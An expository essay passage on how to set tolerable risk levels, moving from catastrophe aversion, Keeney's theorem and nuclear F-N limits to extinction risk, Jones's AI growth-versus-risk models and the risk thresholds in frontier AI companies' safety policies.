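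Comparing options one piece at a time can also hide a clear answer, as the philosopher Caspar Hare noticed. Suppose a coin toss will decide the commuter's job. The first arrangement gives her the office job on heads and guiding on tails, with 100 extra dollars either way. The second gives her guiding on heads and the office job on tails, with nothing extra. However the coin lands, she does not prefer the first arrangement's result to the second's. Yet both give her an even chance of each job, and the first adds 100 dollars for certain. Hare concludes that she should choose the first. Using the range leads to the same answer, because the first arrangement is 100 dollars better at every price.

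Suppose a government accepts any price between 4 million and 60 million dollars per life. A road measure would save 3 lives for 15 million dollars, or 5 million each. A reactor measure would save 1 life for 50 million. Both prices are inside the range, so officials may accept or reject either measure when they consider it alone. That gives four possible policies. The last two columns of the table show the value of the lives saved minus the cost, in millions of dollars, at each end of the range.

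| Policy | Cost (millions) | Lives saved | At 4 million per life | At 60 million per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road measure only | 15 | 3 | −3 | 165 |
| Reactor measure only | 50 | 1 | −46 | 10 |
| Both measures | 65 | 4 | −49 | 175 |

Funding neither measure is best at the bottom of the range, funding both is best at the top, and funding only the road measure is best at any price for a life between 5 million and 50 million dollars. The range therefore allows all three policies. It does not allow funding only the reactor measure, because that costs 35 million dollars more than funding only the road measure and saves two fewer people, which makes it worse at any price for a life.

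The same thing can happen when two agencies each make one of these decisions. If the road agency refuses to pay 5 million dollars per life saved and the reactor agency agrees to pay 50 million, neither has broken any rule that applies to it alone. But the government as a whole has made a dominated choice, as it did when it set unequal prices for rail and buses. An auditor can show this and recommend moving the money without knowing the right price or which agency was wrong.

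Her argument depends on the lives being the same in every way that matters. Suppose the reactor measure would also spare a town from evacuation, and officials have no exact rate of exchange between a town and a life. Funding only the reactor measure may be defensible, but the officials would have to say that protecting the town could be worth at least two lives and 35 million dollars. If they would not say this about a town threatened by a flood, they have not found a difference between the hazards that justifies treating them differently.

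## Do larger disasters call for a lower tolerance?

A reactor accident could kill many people at once, whereas cars kill a few at a time. Many people think this alone is a reason to be stricter about reactors. In *What is the value of preventing a fatality?*, Wolff imagines an accident that happens once in 100,000 years and kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is one death a year, but in most centuries nobody would die. British roads, by contrast, had a "steady stream" of 3,000 to 4,000 deaths a year. Wolff asks whether we should be more cautious about the reactor because so many could die, or less cautious because the accident would be so rare.

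Expected utility theory already implies a lower limit on the acceptable probability of a larger disaster. If losing 1,000 lives is a thousand times as bad as losing one, the limit is about a thousandth as high for the same benefit. People disagree about whether the limit should fall faster than the death toll rises. Those who think it should are catastrophe averse, meaning they prefer many small accidents to one large accident with the same expected number of deaths.

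### Four ways to expect one death

Linnerooth-Bayer compares four dangers to a group of 1,000 people. In each of them the expected number of deaths is exactly one.

| Danger | Chance that anyone dies | Chance that ten or more die |
|---|---|---|
| Each person runs a separate risk of 1 in 1,000 | 63% | About 1 in 9 million |
| A chemical has a 10% chance of being harmful, and if it is, each person runs a risk of 1 in 100 | 10% | About 5% |
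| A single event with a chance of 1 in 1,000 would kill everyone | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Two people each run a separate risk of 1 in 2, and the rest run none | 75% | 0 |

Linnerooth-Bayer thinks that someone might prefer the separate risks to the single event because they dislike large death tolls as such. This invites the objection that they value a life more highly if its owner dies alongside others. Or they might dislike a single chance event deciding everyone's fate, and prefer that each person's fate be decided separately. She finds this preference easier to defend, because it is close to wanting control over one's own risks. But anyone who holds it must apply it to small groups too, such as 40 bus passengers who could all die from one mistake by the driver.

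### Keeney's theorem

The table also shows that a very unfair arrangement can have the smallest worst case. Ralph Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) proved that there is a general conflict between catastrophe aversion and sharing risks fairly.

Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, explains the conflict with two people, Ann and Bob. An official can choose a policy under which Ann certainly dies and Bob certainly lives, or one under which each has an independent half chance of dying. Let u(n) be the value that the official places on n deaths. If they share the risk, there is a quarter chance that neither dies, a half chance that one does and a quarter chance that both do. The official therefore prefers sharing when

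¼·u(0) + ½·u(1) + ¼·u(2) > u(1),

which simplifies to

u(0) + u(2) > 2·u(1).

In other words, the second death must add less harm than the first. But a catastrophe-averse official would rather have one death for certain than an even chance of two deaths or none. That requires u(1) to be greater than ½·u(0) + ½·u(2), so that

u(0) + u(2) < 2·u(1).

No set of values satisfies both conditions. If the official assigns 0 to no deaths, −1 to one death and −2.5 to two deaths, sharing the risk has an expected value of −1.125. That is worse than the −1 for Ann's certain death, so he lets Ann die.

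The same thing happens with less extreme risks. If two people's risks are independent, the chance that both die is the product of their probabilities of death. Changing those probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each leaves the expected number of deaths at one but raises the chance that both die from 0.09 to 0.25. Keeney's result covers groups of any size.

The theorem assumes that the official cares only about the number of deaths. Linnerooth-Bayer takes this as a reason to doubt that expected utility is the right test of rationality, since most people also care how the odds came about. But the official can satisfy expected utility if he counts singling Ann out as a harm in itself, worth, say, −0.2. Her certain death is then worth −1.2, so he prefers to share the risk while remaining averse to two deaths at once. He is consistent as long as he counts the same harm whenever a policy singles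 someone out.

Keeney also assumed that the risks are independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, point out that this is rarely true of hurricanes, terrorist attacks or industrial accidents. Ann and Bob can each have a half chance of dying in several ways:

| How the risks are linked | Chance that both die |
|---|---|
| They draw lots and exactly one dies | 0 |
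| Their risks are independent | ¼ |
| They share one aircraft, and both die or neither does | ½ |

Drawing lots is perfectly fair beforehand and rules out the worst case. An official who can change how risks are linked, for instance by housing workers apart, may therefore not have to choose between fairness and avoiding catastrophe.

Which link is best also depends on who Ann and Bob are. In another of Stefánsson's examples, they are the only two doctors in a remote village, so the village has a strong reason to keep them apart. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that if one of four aircraft is defective and nobody knows which, a family of four should be encouraged to fly together, since each person's risk is the same either way and almost nobody would be left to grieve. In both examples, the effect on the survivors matters more than the number of deaths.

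### Are people averse to catastrophe?

Regulators have often assumed that the public is catastrophe averse. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that people seemed more willing to accept a large toll from many small accidents than a smaller toll from rare, severe ones. Surveys mostly find the opposite. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) reviewed studies that asked people to choose between policies affecting other people's lives. Of the 19 results it lists, 13 showed a preference for the riskier distribution of deaths, three showed catastrophe aversion and three were mixed.

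In Jones-Lee and Loomes's study of the London Underground, only 20 per cent of people thought 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67 per cent thought the separate accidents were worse. In a study of road accidents, Rheinberger estimated that the harm people saw in an accident was proportional to the number of deaths raised to the power 0.84. An accident that killed ten people therefore seemed only about seven times as bad as one that killed one person.

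Some of this evidence is about fairness rather than scale. In a study by Keller and Sarin, a health officer can distribute a limited supply of serum so that each of 100 islanders has a 10 per cent chance of dying, or so that 50 northerners have a 5 per cent chance and 50 southerners a 15 per cent chance. Of 53 people, 52 chose equal doses. That option is technically the more catastrophic, but the two distributions of deaths are almost identical, with standard deviations of 3.00 and 2.96 around an average of ten. The participants thought it unfair to leave the southerners at greater risk, and their answers about which option was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly.

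The contrary evidence is no firmer. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, asked whether society should accept the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 or expose all 100 to independent risks of 1 in 100. Of 118 people, 100 chose the certain death. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 chose the independent risks.

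Wording can also reverse the answers. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people and offered a choice between a programme with a certain result and one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The share of people choosing the certain programme was 72 per cent when its result was described as 200 people saved, and 22 per cent when it was described as 400 people dying. When James Druckman later gave people both descriptions together, 43 per cent chose the certain programme.

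Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, object to measuring the harm of an accident by any formula based on the number of deaths. They argue that an accident also matters as a signal of future trouble. A fault at a new kind of reactor may reveal a danger at every reactor of that design even if it kills nobody, while a coach crash that kills 30 people may reveal nothing new. An official who cares only about expected deaths should be more alarmed by the fault than by the crash, because the fault raises the number of deaths he should expect in future.

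These surveys undermine the claim that strict rules for large accidents reflect what the public wants, but they do not show that it is irrational for an official to be catastrophe averse. Most of them concern fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they are a poor guide to attitudes about the loss of a country or a species.

### How safety rules treat scale

In the 1960s the British nuclear regulator Frank Reginald Farmer argued that safety analysts should consider the whole range of accidents, including smaller and more likely ones, instead of concentrating on the worst credible one. He drew a curve showing the highest acceptable frequency for accidents of each severity. On the Farmer curve, an accident with twice the consequences must be at most about half as likely.

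Several European countries now use a related diagram, which plots the number of deaths N against the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Regulators draw a line of the form

F(N) = C / N^γ

and treat any plant above it as intolerable. If γ is 1, the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the death toll. If γ is greater than 1, it falls faster, and Rheinberger and Treich count the regulator as catastrophe averse.

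For many years, Dutch guidelines for hazardous plants used a γ of 2. The table compares the Dutch line with a proportional line that starts from the same point.

| Deaths in one accident | Proportional line, per year | Dutch line, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

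In effect, the Dutch line gives each death in an accident that kills 1,000 people a hundred times the weight of a death in an accident that kills ten.

This weighting can lead to more deaths. Suppose a company can build one plant where an accident would kill 1,000 people, or ten smaller plants where an accident at any one would kill 100. The Dutch line allows the large plant at most one expected death in a million years. It allows the ten small plants together one in 10,000 years, a hundred times as many. A factor of ten comes from applying the limit to each plant separately, and would arise even under the proportional line. The other factor of ten comes from the Dutch line's steeper slope.

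Rheinberger and Treich complain that limits of this kind have no good theoretical foundation. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies expected deaths by the VSL, gives no extra weight to large accidents. Sarah Lichtenstein and her colleagues thought officials have a moral duty to save as many people as they can, which also rules out giving large accidents extra weight.

The best reply is that large accidents do harm that a count of deaths leaves out. They can overwhelm hospitals, destroy a town's economy or kill everyone who knows how to run its water supply. Stefánsson suggests that "fatalities" in Keeney's definition must stand for the total loss of welfare, because some losses destabilise a society more than others. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares the certain death of 200 Americans with a one in a million chance that 200 million die, and argues that the government should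 give priority to the second danger. Losing two thirds of the population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people, because the country might not recover.

This reasoning supports giving a large accident extra weight only where the extra harm is likely. A plane crash that kills 200 strangers from many different cities may do little more damage to society than 200 separate road deaths. An official will therefore do better to add up the indirect harms of each accident than to raise its death toll to a fixed power.

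### Kent on the risk of destroying the Earth

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, by the physicist Adrian Kent (2003), examines a danger that would leave no survivors. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York State, some people worried that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself and eventually consume the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also tried to use astronomical evidence to set an upper limit on the probability, since cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature.

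One group used the observed rate of exploding stars and put the probability below 1 in 50 million over the collider's planned ten years. The other used the survival of the Moon and got limits between 1 in 50 billion and 1 in 100,000, depending on its assumptions. In the first version of its paper, this second group wrote that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". It removed such remarks after Kent criticised them.

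Kent multiplied these limits by the world population, then about 6 billion. A probability of 1 in 50 million gives 120 expected deaths, and 1 in 100,000 gives 60,000. These figures are upper bounds, and the true risk may well have been zero. Kent argues that a limit can reassure people by itself only if they would go ahead knowing the risk was that high. He thinks no government would have approved a collider certain to kill 120 people.

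The leader of a safety panel at the European laboratory CERN called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. His reaction is understandable if we consider the risk to a single person, because 1 in 50 million over ten years is 1 in 500 million a year, 500 times smaller than the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. But Lundgren and Stefánsson's objection to the de minimis principle applies here too, because a tiny risk to each person can still mean many expected deaths when everyone faces it.

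Kent appeals to the principle that people are cautious about large losses, which the surveys do not support. His comparison needs only the weaker assumption that harm grows at least in proportion to the number of deaths. Rheinberger's exponent of 0.84 violates that assumption, but an exponent that fits answers about road accidents is not credible at this scale. It would make killing 6 billion people only about 160 million times as bad as killing one, so each victim would count for less than 3 per cent of a life. A 1 in 50 million chance of killing them all would then be about as bad as three single deaths, instead of the 120 that proportionality gives.

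Kent also compared the collider with British policy on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk from a disposal site until it was below 1 in a million a year, for events that would typically kill about five people. If the same number of expected deaths is acceptable from a global catastrophe, its probability must be below about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. The limit on the collider's risk inferred from exploding stars was about 2 million times higher than that.

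This comparison is less convincing than the one with 120 certain deaths. A target for waste sites reflects what it costs operators to meet it and what the sites are for, so applying it to a collider repeats the mistake of comparing probabilities without benefits. Kent accepts part of this criticism, but replies that a defender who relies on benefits must say that the risk is worth taking and can no longer call it negligible. At the US Department of Transportation's current VSL, 120 expected deaths count as about $1.7 billion and 60,000 as $852 billion. A defender could perhaps argue that the physics was worth the smaller amount.

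Some officials and scientists suggested a different yardstick, the natural risk of extinction from a large asteroid, which Kent puts at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year. He answers that the existence of one danger does not justify adding another. A company that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that many more die of natural causes.

### When nobody is left

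All these calculations count only people alive now. Kent asks whether it would be much worse to kill everyone than to kill almost everyone and leave the planet habitable. The number of immediate deaths is nearly the same, so anyone who answers yes must think extinction destroys something besides the people who die.

Counting future lives could justify a lower tolerance for extinction. Kent supposes that 10 billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, each for 100 years. That comes to 10¹⁷ lives, 10 million times as many as exist at one time. If future lives count as much as present ones, his limit on the annual risk falls from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²².

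Kent admits that it is hard to say who would bear this loss, since the people in question would never exist, and some philosophers conclude that nobody would. Jan Narveson argued in the 1970s that morality is about making people happy and is neutral about making happy people. On that view, extinction is terrible for those who die in it, but the absence of later generations harms no one. Writers also disagree about what to count. The judge Richard Posner valued the loss from extinction in the year 2100 at 336 quadrillion dollars, or 28 million dollars for each of the 12 billion people then alive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks that sums like this are far too small.

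The disagreement has a large effect on which risks are worth taking. Stefánsson asks what chance of extinction we should accept to raise the world's output by 0.1 per cent. If output is 110 trillion dollars a year and 8 billion people are alive, the gain is about 14 dollars per person. At 14.20 dollars per micromort, a single year's gain would justify a chance of extinction of about 1 in a million. If future lives count as Kent supposes, the highest acceptable chance is about 1 in 10 trillion. Both answers come from the same formula and the same attitude to risk, so people who accept different limits may disagree only about the value of the future.

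Expected utility still implies that some chance of extinction is worth taking for a modest gain, which Stefánsson notes many people find hard to accept. Treating extinction as infinitely bad would, as with a single death, rule out anything that carried the slightest risk of it. Counting future lives also makes the benefits larger. If a collider had a 10⁻²⁰ chance of leading to a discovery that saved humanity from some other disaster, that would outweigh a 10⁻²² chance of the collider destroying humanity. Kent's strictest limit is therefore much less secure than his arithmetic makes it seem, because nobody can estimate such small probabilities for either the risk or the benefit.

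Extinction also calls for caution regardless of how we value future lives, because nobody can learn from it. Engineers can improve a road layout after people die on it, but an estimate of extinction risk has to be right the first time. Suppose analysts put the chance of a global disaster at 1 in 1,000,000, but there is a 1 per cent chance that their reasoning contains a mistake and the true chance is 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then about 11 in 1,000,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. A government could therefore use the same risk limit for every hazard and still demand much stronger evidence before allowing one that could cause extinction.

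For some dangers there may be no calculation to check. Stefánsson thinks experts who give a probability of human extinction from AI would readily admit that they are guessing. Kent recommends that governments agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and that the people who judge whether the experiment meets those limits have no stake in it going ahead.

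## Do the safety limits of other industries apply to AI?

Some people who build AI systems have estimated the chance that their work will kill everyone. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned over the danger of human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the surge of public attention that followed. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the odds of extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has said 10 to 20 per cent, and Elon Musk has said up to 20 per cent. In The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, says that the company's more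 senior employees generally worry more.

No regulator would accept odds like these from a reactor or an airliner, so critics accuse AI developers, and the governments that permit their work, of holding AI to a looser standard than everything else. The comparison can also favor AI. Someone who thinks the danger from AI is tiny may tell the commuter that she has no grounds for refusing AI if she drives, flies and supports nuclear power.

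### What a refinery would accept

In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil risk assessor makes the case against AI developers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) opposes building superintelligent AI but published the essay as its author's own view. He writes that a well-run American refinery routinely accepts at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a death each year from any one source. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission.

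The essay also quotes an account of Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the first atomic bomb. Some scientists feared the bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, and Compton decided he would leave the project if the chance was above 3 in 1,000,000. For AI, the essay takes a figure of 5 to 10 per cent from a 2023 survey of experts, and accuses the field of "far greater recklessness than Arthur Compton".

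The table makes the same comparison with Hubinger's figure of 10 per cent. He gave that figure as a minimum, but the table uses it as an exact value and, where the limit is yearly, spreads it evenly over ten years.

| Limit | Hubinger's figure in the same unit | How many times the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Refinery: 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 100 a year | 100 |
| NASA: 1 in 270 per mission | 1 in 10 for the decade | 27 |
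| Compton: 3 in 1,000,000 for the project | 1 in 10 for the decade | 33,000 |

The refinery's limit is for the death of one person, so the real gap is much larger than the table suggests.

The engineer himself cautions against taking the comparison at face value, because the survey figure covers a whole field of technology, while the refinery's limit covers one source of risk for one year. He adds that the comparison leaves out the benefits of AI and the value of future lives.

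Leaving out the benefits matters most if the charge of incoherence is against an individual developer. The risk worth taking depends on what the option offers, so exceeding a refinery's risk limit is not evidence of incoherence. By the formula p < b/(b + L), a 10 per cent risk is worth taking only if the gain from success is more than a ninth as large as the loss from failure. A developer who accepts Hubinger's figure and carries on must therefore think that success would be worth more than a ninth of everything that extinction would destroy. That is a very large claim, and the safety limits for refineries and spacecraft don't help us judge it.

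Compton's limit depends on his values too. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so a chance of 3 in 1,000,000 meant about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war killed on an average day. If he had counted only people then alive, he could have accepted a much larger risk to end the war a week sooner. His limit makes more sense if he thought extinction would destroy something of value besides those people's lives. A critic who wants AI developers to adopt his limit needs to defend that view too.

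The charge is stronger against governments, because of consent. Astronauts volunteer and refinery workers take the job for pay, but AI developers would be imposing their risk on everyone. HSE's limit on imposed risks rests on a right to protection that holds whatever the benefits, so the same reasoning applies to any hazard that one group imposes on another. Suppose a government closes a chemical plant for exposing its neighbours to twice the limit, but lets an AI company expose the same people to a risk that the government itself believes is a hundred times the limit. The government needs to name a difference between the two cases other than the size of their benefits.

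It might say that refusing would achieve nothing. Closing the plant removes the danger, but if one country stops its AI companies, companies elsewhere may build the same systems. Whether refusing would achieve anything depends on what other countries would do, and the answer may change if they are willing to stop too.

None of this involves the cost of safety. The accusation would concern cost if a regulator made refineries pay for a precaution but let AI companies skip a cheaper one that would prevent as many expected deaths.

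### A failure rate and a guess

A refinery's figure and Hubinger's are also different kinds of probability. Safety engineers usually have years of records and detailed models of how equipment fails. Nobody has a record of what happens when people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, so an estimate of extinction risk mostly reflects how convincing someone finds the arguments.

Some uses of AI have measurable failure rates. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a two-stage test modelled on aircraft certification. First, a public authority sets the acceptable probability of failure and the conditions in which the system will operate. Then testers feed the system many slightly altered inputs, record how close each one comes to producing a wrong answer, and estimate an upper bound on the failure rate. On networks small enough for the failure rate to be calculated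 exactly, the estimates were within 1 per cent of the true figure. The paper demonstrates the method on an automatic braking system for cars.

Their method covers random errors but not deliberate attacks, and it assumes the measured scores follow a bell curve, which is not always true. Chatbots are harder to certify because they are sensitive to small changes in wording. Levy and Perl cite a finding that leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time after minor changes to the phrasing or layout.

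Where AI replaces part of a system that regulators already control, the existing limit should normally apply. A flight has the same passengers and benefits whether ordinary software or a neural network controls the aircraft, so a looser limit for the network would need a special reason. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue the same about weapons and critical infrastructure in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They write that the large general-purpose models now entering military use must meet the limits that other defence systems already meet.

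No test of this kind can measure the chance of extinction, but the guesses are still relevant. If an official gives Hubinger's figure a 1 in 100 chance of being right and otherwise thinks the danger is zero, the official's overall probability is 1 in 10,000 a year, which is HSE's limit for imposed risks.

Regulators in other industries also put the burden of proof on the company. An aircraft manufacturer cannot get a new design approved by arguing that its crash rate is unknown. The engineer at MIRI says that mature industries do not begin operations they cannot show to be safe enough. A government can demand evidence of safety from AI companies without accepting anyone's guess about the risk of extinction.

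### What could make a 10 per cent risk worth taking?

The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works out how large a chance of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth, if it maximises expected utility. In his first model, running an advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and brings a fixed yearly chance of killing everyone. A planner chooses how long to run it. Another year adds growth of g and a chance δ of losing every future year of life, so the planner should continue until

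(value of a year of life) / (yearly consumption per person) = g/δ.

Jones puts the left side at about 6 for Americans today, because they value a year of life at about 250,000 dollars and consume about 40,000 dollars a year. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, the right side is 10, so the planner starts the AI and stops it when people are rich enough for the left side to reach 10. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the right side is 5, so the planner never starts it. Jones invented both risks for illustration.

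The planner stops sooner if extra consumption loses its value faster, which Jones measures with a number γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to utility. If γ is higher, utility approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. With a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent and γ = 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk is 33 per cent. With γ = 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years at a total risk of 4 per cent, and with γ = 3 after 2.4 years at 2 per cent.

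In the second model, the planner decides once whether to adopt AI, and the whole risk comes at the start. Take γ = 2, where utility is

u(c) = 7 − 1/c,

and c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Utility is 6 now, and even infinite wealth would raise it only to 7. If consumption grows at a rate g, the future is worth

7/r − 1/(r + g)

per person now alive. Here r is the rate at which future years count for less. Jones sets it at 2 per cent, half for deaths and half for discounting net of births.

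Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and the future is worth 325. With AI, it grows by 10 per cent and the future is worth about 341.7 if everyone survives. The planner should adopt AI if (1 − p) × 341.7 is more than 325, where p is the chance of extinction, so the highest acceptable p is 4.9 per cent. If AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, r falls to 1.5 per cent and the future is worth about 458, which raises the highest acceptable p to 29 per cent.

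Jones repeats the calculation for other values of γ, and for an AI so productive that consumption immediately becomes infinite. The table shows the highest acceptable chance of extinction in each case.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
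| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, a 10 per cent risk is far too high if AI only makes people richer, even infinitely richer, but acceptable if it doubles their lifespans. The utility people get from money has an upper limit. This limit doesn't apply to longer lives, because the planner is trading years of life for years of life.

Two people who both accept Hubinger's figure could therefore coherently disagree about whether to build AI, perhaps because their incomes differ. Jones notes that extra consumption matters more to poor people, so they have more reason than rich people to take the gamble.

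Their attitudes to risk could also explain it. If we count only discounted years of life, the total is 50 without AI and about 66.7 with it. A person who maximises expected utility accepts a chance of extinction of up to 25 per cent. Someone with the risk function r(p) = p² accepts only up to about 13 per cent, because they require (1 − p)² × 66.7 to be more than 50.

The highest acceptable risk also falls if there is a better alternative than never building AI. Suppose that building it now carries a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and that five years of safety research would cut this to 5 per cent. Building now is worth 0.9 × 66.7, or 60 discounted years. Waiting is worth about 62, because the planner gives up some early benefits but is less likely to lose everything. Building now is therefore the wrong choice, even though it is better than never building. Jones leaves the option of waiting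 out of his calculations, though he says that it may be best to delay until nobody can lower the risk further.

*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, an essay for effective altruists, adds a six-month pause to Jones's first model. The pause lowers the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent, but in most of the cases considered, the lost growth outweighs the extra safety. The essay also allows for ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year without AI, which in one case shortens how long AI is worth running from 37 years to 15.

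Jones's numbers can look stranger when the planner gives more weight to the future. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI does not lengthen lives, because the planner has more to lose. If AI does lengthen lives, the limit rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because Jones holds the birth rate constant and halving the death rate therefore makes the population grow faster for ever. The combined rate r then falls from 0.55 to 0.05 per cent, which makes the future about eleven times as valuable.

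Few people would accept a 91 per cent chance of extinction for that reason. Anyone who thinks extra people do not make the world better can reject this number, but would also have to count extinction as a smaller loss than Jones does.

### If the risk from AI is small

The charge against the commuter depends on a guess about AI risk far below Hubinger's. Suppose she and her neighbour agree that AI has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing everyone each year. Her yearly risk of dying in traffic is about a hundred times higher, so the neighbour says she has no grounds for objecting to AI while she keeps driving.

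If he means that she should have one limit for every hazard, he is committing the sheer size fallacy. He can repair the argument by adding four premises:

- AI benefits her as much as driving does.
- She has as much say over AI as over her own driving.
- She cannot get the same benefits more safely, for instance from less powerful AI or from the same AI a few years later.
- It makes no difference to her that everyone would die together.

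With all four, her objection is hard to defend. She can coherently reject any of them, and may have good reason to.

Jones accepts something close to the last premise. In his model a 10 per cent chance of extinction is equivalent to the deaths of 10 per cent of the population, because for each person both "involve a 10% chance of dying". He does not use this to argue that anyone is being inconsistent. He says many people feel the two risks are different, and that taking this into account could lead to lower limits.

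The neighbour's argument has some merit if we count only people now alive. A 1 in 1,000,000 chance per year of killing all 8 billion of them means 8,000 expected deaths a year, less than a quarter of the number who die on American roads. But the commuter may also care that nobody would be left afterwards, and she may apply this concern to asteroids and engineered viruses as much as to AI. If so, her objection passes the test for cited differences.

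Her support for nuclear power does not settle the matter either. She may favour reactors because they would replace coal plants, whose smoke kills more people. By the same reasoning, she should welcome an AI system that replaces something more dangerous, such as a driving system that crashes less often than people do. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a standard for safety-critical systems, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a reason to test the system more widely before trusting its crash rate. If the rate holds up, the right comparison is still with a human driver making the same journey.

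The neighbour might instead accuse her of having a different attitude to risk when AI is involved. As Armendt's example suggested, a person can become more cautious as the stakes grow without choosing an option that is worse in every state. That would be a defence against the charge, but it would be an equally good defence for a developer who becomes bolder as the stakes grow.

### What the companies have promised

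Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have mostly avoided stating any limit on the probability of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish two kinds of limit. A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be, as HSE's limits do. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the company must add safeguards. One of OpenAI's is reached when, for several months, AI can improve models five times as fast as they improved in 2024.

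Koessler and colleagues thought risk thresholds were better in principle, partly because they help a company spend its safety budget consistently and make it harder to decide afterwards that a risk was acceptable. But they thought estimates of the risks from AI were too unreliable to base decisions on directly, and that companies have a reason to produce low ones. They recommended that companies set risk thresholds, use them to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. American nuclear regulators do something similar when they use risk limits to decide which safety measures to require.

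By the end of 2025 the companies had capability thresholds, but had mostly skipped the first step of setting a risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. The highest scores for setting a risk tolerance were 22 per cent for Meta, 16 for OpenAI and 13 for xAI. No company stated a tolerance that combined probability and severity.

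Some AI companies had set a threshold for the severity of a disaster. xAI's policy used more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, and OpenAI's defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Neither company specified how likely such a disaster could be before it would stop. Such a policy is compatible with accepting a 1 in 10 chance of disaster or a 1 in 10,000,000 chance.

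The scores measure what companies have written down, so a company could behave better or worse than its score suggests. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so the low marks partly reflect their view that AI companies should work as those industries do.

New laws rely on these policies. Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a policy that meets certain criteria. California requires large developers to publish their policies and can fine them up to 1 million dollars for each violation. But a company doesn't violate its policy by exceeding a probability limit that the policy doesn't include, whereas HSE sets such limits itself.

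*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that safety practices at AI companies often depart from established risk management and may even undermine it. One reason is that most AI risk management standards predate general-purpose models. Levy and Perl (2026) reported that no major regulatory scheme in Europe, China or the United States stated an acceptable risk in numbers.

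Under some policies, companies also measure their own risk against their rivals'. According to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor had already built an equally dangerous system without them, since "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI's policy had a similar clause.

Such a clause can be coherent for each company but lead to disaster when they all follow it. Suppose there are five companies, and the chance of extinction is 10 per cent if any of them continues and 1 per cent if they all stop. A company that expects the others to continue gains no safety by stopping alone. So all five continue, and the risk is ten times what it would be if they had agreed to stop. As with the road and reactor agencies, the fault is visible only when all the decisions are considered together.

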